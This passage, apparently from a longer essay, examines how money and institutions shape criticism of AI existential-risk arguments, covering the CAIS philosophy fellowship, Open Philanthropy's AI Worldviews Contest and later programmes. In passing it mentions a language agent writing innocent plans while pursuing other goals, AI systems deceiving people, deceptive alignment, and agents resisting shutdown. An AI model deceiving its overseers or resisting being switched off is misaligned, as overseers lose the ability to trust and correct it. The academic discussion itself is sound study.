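A simple case shows how weak such a bias can be. Suppose an agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, and it values each of the four at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, which is seldom very high. It will be the best choice about 29% of the time, compared with 35% for each certain outcome. The agent is therefore slightly less likely to choose the coin toss than either certain outcome, but nobody could predict its choice with confidence.

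Bostrom's argument assumes that power "promotes" almost any goal, but philosophers disagree about what promoting a goal is. On one account, an act promotes a goal by making it more probable, and on another, by fitting it in the right way. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that neither account supports Bostrom's frightening conclusion.

"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe", by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, argues for the claim in its title. A language agent calls a language model repeatedly to plan and act, and stores its goals and beliefs as ordinary sentences. Its developers can state a goal in words and read its plans, which makes it somewhat easier to align. The argument depends on those sentences actually driving the agent's behavior, so it would fail if a model learned to write innocent plans while pursuing something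 else.

Other fellows gave reasons for more concern. D'Alessandro argued that AI governed by standard moral rules need not be especially safe, and Goldstein contributed to a survey of ways AI systems had already deceived people. Thornley gave reasons for both more and less concern. He denied that theorems show capable agents must pursue one consistent goal, as insiders had often assumed, but he also proved three theorems about how hard it is to make a useful agent that doesn't resist being switched off.

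The fellowship tolerated dissent, and its page invited fellows to critique the literature. Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini and Gallow also had university posts to return to, which makes it less risky to disagree with a temporary employer. Outside critics could also use the fellows' results. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* cites Gallow on the difference between saying that power would help an agent and saying that the agent will seek it. The Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad's former employer, published the paper.

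The fellows first asked insiders to comment on many of their drafts, which *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* collects on the Alignment Forum. Several of the drafts then went to academic journals, whose referees need not share the forum's assumptions. A philosopher can therefore learn from insiders without needing their approval to publish.

### Where the fellows went

Goldstein moved to the University of Hong Kong, according to Lawfare's *Simon Goldstein* page. Thornley went to the Global Priorities Institute, according to the University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley* page, and later to MIT. Harding continued her doctorate at Stanford, which she expected to finish in 2026, according to her CV. She also became an affiliate of the MINT Lab, a research group on AI ethics, according to the lab's *Jacqueline Harding* page.

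All three stayed in universities and kept working on AI. In a later paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne were sympathetic to the point that an AI might want power but not enough to destroy humanity, just as states compete without destroying every rival. Thornley says on the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley* page that working on AI existential safety is the most effective way to reduce existential risk. He is an insider, but a university pays his salary. The fellowship may have helped to change what these philosophers study.

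The fellowship's effect on the fellows' beliefs is much harder to judge. Some were not outsiders when they arrived. Long, for example, had helped interview the relative optimists for AI Impacts in 2019. The terms also favoured applicants who wanted to work on AI safety. Under *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, someone asked whether fellows could continue their own research, and one of the organisers replied that they would have to do unrelated work in their free time. A philosopher who thought AI risk was nonsense would have had to put aside work she cared about for seven months. Some may have applied mainly for the $60,000, which would weaken this self-selection, but the organisers also chose among the applicants.

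Without a record of what the fellows believed in January 2023, readers can't tell from their papers whether their views changed in either direction. A decision theorist might raise her estimate of AI risk from 2% to 10% and still publish a criticism of instrumental convergence, because she found a flaw in that argument but became more worried because of a different one.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

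Open Philanthropy (2023) set aside $225,000 for its AI Worldviews Contest, a smaller successor to a competition by the defunct Future Fund. Entrants could write about the chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2043, or about the chance of catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The judges' own answers to the first question ran from about 10% to about 45%. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries and six winners:

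| Prize | Authors | Subject of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | Deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimates of catastrophe and takeover based on comparable past events |
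| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Uncertainty about each step makes low-risk futures likelier than they look |

Five of the six essays supported a lower estimate of the danger, and the sixth, on markets, argued that powerful AI was further away. Schukraft, who ran the contest, was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, since the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own view. For the same reason, the fact that sceptics won every prize is no evidence that they were right.

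The essay on markets argues that someone who expects AI to make everyone rich in 20 years, or to kill everyone, has less reason to save now. If many investors expected this, they would save less and borrow more, and long-term interest rates would rise. Rates had not risen, so either investors did not expect such AI or they were badly wrong. Several commenters answered that everyone already knew investors weren't thinking about it. Matthew Barnett, later a founder of Mechanize, raised the more damaging objection that excited investors might rush to lend and push rates down.

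Bates's essay combined the answers of many forecasters, and its low result depended partly on how he averaged them. If one person puts a risk at 50% and another at 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used, gives about 3%. The forecaster Jaime Sevilla defended that method but objected that Bates had treated people's answers to successive steps as independent. If half the forecasters give each of two steps 90% and the rest give each 10%, multiplying each person's own answers and then averaging the results gives 41%. Treating the answers as independent mixes one person's first answer with another's second, which lowers the average to 25%.

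Schukraft said that the winning entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". The arguments may have been weak, or the judges may have been hard to persuade. Mowshowitz, who had published a rebuttal of the markets essay, complained that nobody outside could tell which points the judges had found useful. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind, which would have been the most valuable information to publish.

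Some readers worried that the money had made the sceptics seem more credible than they deserved. One expected people to defer to the funder's judgement and put weak essays on reading lists. Another was upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to be moving away from the problem just as it was becoming urgent. Money from an insider can raise a critic's standing among other insiders, who might otherwise not have read him.

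Little evidence suggests that the prizes turned outsiders into insiders. Pope was already an insider, and within months of winning he and Belrose launched AI Optimists. Cohen revised his essay with Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist. Winners didn't have to join anything, but the contest was a poor way to make a living. Prize money averaged about $1,670 per entry, or roughly $10 an hour for an essay that took a month of full-time work. A fellow at the Center for AI Safety was guaranteed $60,000 whatever she concluded.

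Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute's future research. It later gave the institute a separate $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. In this case, a funder that takes AI risk seriously paid for years of measurement and kept paying after the results proved awkward for it. These sums are small compared with its total spending on AI.

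### Whether anyone is paid to argue the other side

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2070 at around 10%, argued that a small and clever community had spent years looking for arguments that AI was dangerous, while no community had spent as long looking for arguments that it wasn't. He thought this imbalance should lower people's confidence in much higher estimates. He pointed out to Rob Bensinger, who worked in research communications at MIRI, that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to argue that Bensinger was wrong.

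Bensinger replied that MIRI did not exist to make people pessimistic. Its founders had wanted to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky changed his mind in the first few years. Peter Thiel, an early donor, had liked their optimism and stopped giving when he found them too gloomy. Similarly, Bensinger said, Bostrom's institute at Oxford would have carried on with other subjects if its researchers had judged the arguments differently. He also cited his published list of reasons to worry less.

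This is a good answer to anyone who thinks MIRI worries about AI because it is paid to, but Sempere had not accused it of that. Suppose ten equally honest groups look into AI risk, and five find it serious. Those five hire staff and write about it for years, while the others publish a short note and return to work on malaria or pandemics. A decade later, a reader finds five institutes on one side and five old notes on the other, though every group followed the arguments honestly. The amount of writing on each side is therefore weak evidence of which groups were right.

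Bensinger also thought the imbalance mattered less as the debate aged. After decades of argument, he thought, a reader might need a few more minutes to find the other side's best points but was unlikely to be missing something enormous. The fellowship gives some reason to doubt this, because it paid philosophers to look for objections, and Gallow and Sharadin found new ones to instrumental convergence years after *Superintelligence*. Their objections weaken one important argument but not others, so Bensinger may be right that nothing decisive is missing.

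Titotal calls the difference in effort a "motivation gap". People who believe that AI may kill everyone have an excellent reason to study it, raise money and answer objections, while people who find the idea unconvincing have almost no reason to, and usually turn to problems that seem real to them. Titotal compares this to religion, where missionaries go door to door but atheists don't, because hardly any atheists care enough to do it. Someone who waited at home to hear from both sides would conclude that atheists had no case.

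The gap also affects the tone of criticism. If indifferent doubters stay silent, those who do write tend to have other motives, such as anger at the movement, political loyalty or the fun of mocking it. Their articles are often hostile or careless, and insiders reasonably find them unpersuasive. Titotal counts himself among these writers, since he writes partly for enjoyment and partly because some prominent people in the movement annoy him. A commenter doubted that money would turn an angry critic into a careful one, and noted that people had done much of the early work on AI risk even though it hurt their income and reputation. Pay may be necessary for long, careful criticism but not sufficient.

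Titotal knows that a motivation gap doesn't make the less motivated side right. The scientists who warned about the ozone layer cared more than the people who were unconcerned, and the scientists were correct. He suggests imagining how strong the sceptics' case would be if they too had a hundred full-time advocates. It is very hard to do this without guessing, and defenders of any neglected theory could ask for the same adjustment. Paying sceptics to work on the question, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, at least produces arguments that people can read.

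### What critics gain by staying outside

The opposite incentive, to dismiss AI risk, is older and in some places stronger. Bensinger argued that machine learning researchers, who greatly outnumber people working on AI risk, have a financial and reputational stake in the view that their work isn't dangerous. Bengio described something similar from his own experience as a researcher. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares doubt about AI risk to other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for its root causes and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. Yampolskiy may be right about some motives, but trying to reduce scepticism is unlikely to show whether any of the sceptics have a good argument.

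Universities protect critics more than they pay them for criticism. A tenured philosopher keeps her salary whatever she thinks of AI, but promotion depends on publications that her discipline respects. For a long time this discouraged philosophers from writing about AI risk on either side. The fellowship helped to change that, because Kirk-Giannini and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, edited an issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which received more than 30 papers. Both sceptics and believers can now advance their careers by writing about the subject.

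Publishers and audiences reward firmness. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna have their own podcast, and in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) they spent an hour criticizing a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. Listeners who come to hear "doomerism" mocked would probably leave if the hosts said they had become worried. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a book to sell, though theirs leaves them more room to change their minds.

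Titotal thought in 2024 that fear of AI had not yet cost AI companies much, and expected them to start funding sceptics once regulation threatened their profits, as oil companies had funded doubt about climate change. Yet some AI companies also hire people who are afraid of AI, including Karnofsky, while Matthews went to work for a funder. One person can also have several sources of income, which makes it hard to explain their opinions by any one of them. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page lists the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh as a professor at Carnegie Mellon, a part-time scientist at Google DeepMind and an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, in addition to her Schmidt fellowship.

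### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

The AI safety community still supports some sceptical philosophy. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss (2025) announced a paper with Helena Ward and Jen Semler that grew out of a project of the Future Impact Group and the Global Priorities Institute. The paper argues that a rational agent need not protect its own goals, because an agent that drops a goal has not failed to pursue any goal it still holds. This contradicts Gallow, who found a bias towards keeping one's desires. The community has therefore supported critics who disagree with one another as well as with Bostrom.

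But such support usually brings critics into contact with other people working on AI safety. The authors met in a reading group. Thornley was a project lead in Future Impact Group's spring 2025 fellowship, which the group advertised as a way to build a career while spending five to ten hours a week on safe AI. The Future of Life Institute has funded doctoral students and postdocs in AI existential safety and governance since 2021, but it took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme.

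University programmes ask for less agreement. Henke (2025), in *Visiting Fellowship*, invited philosophers of AI at any career stage to spend six weeks at the University of London, with a desk and no required view about risk. The University of Oxford has an AI ethics fellowship for people with an established record, who need at least two peer-reviewed publications and a research grant if they have a doctorate. A sceptic about AI risk could apply to either, but neither exists to fund such scepticism, and the six weeks in London leave little time for detailed engagement.
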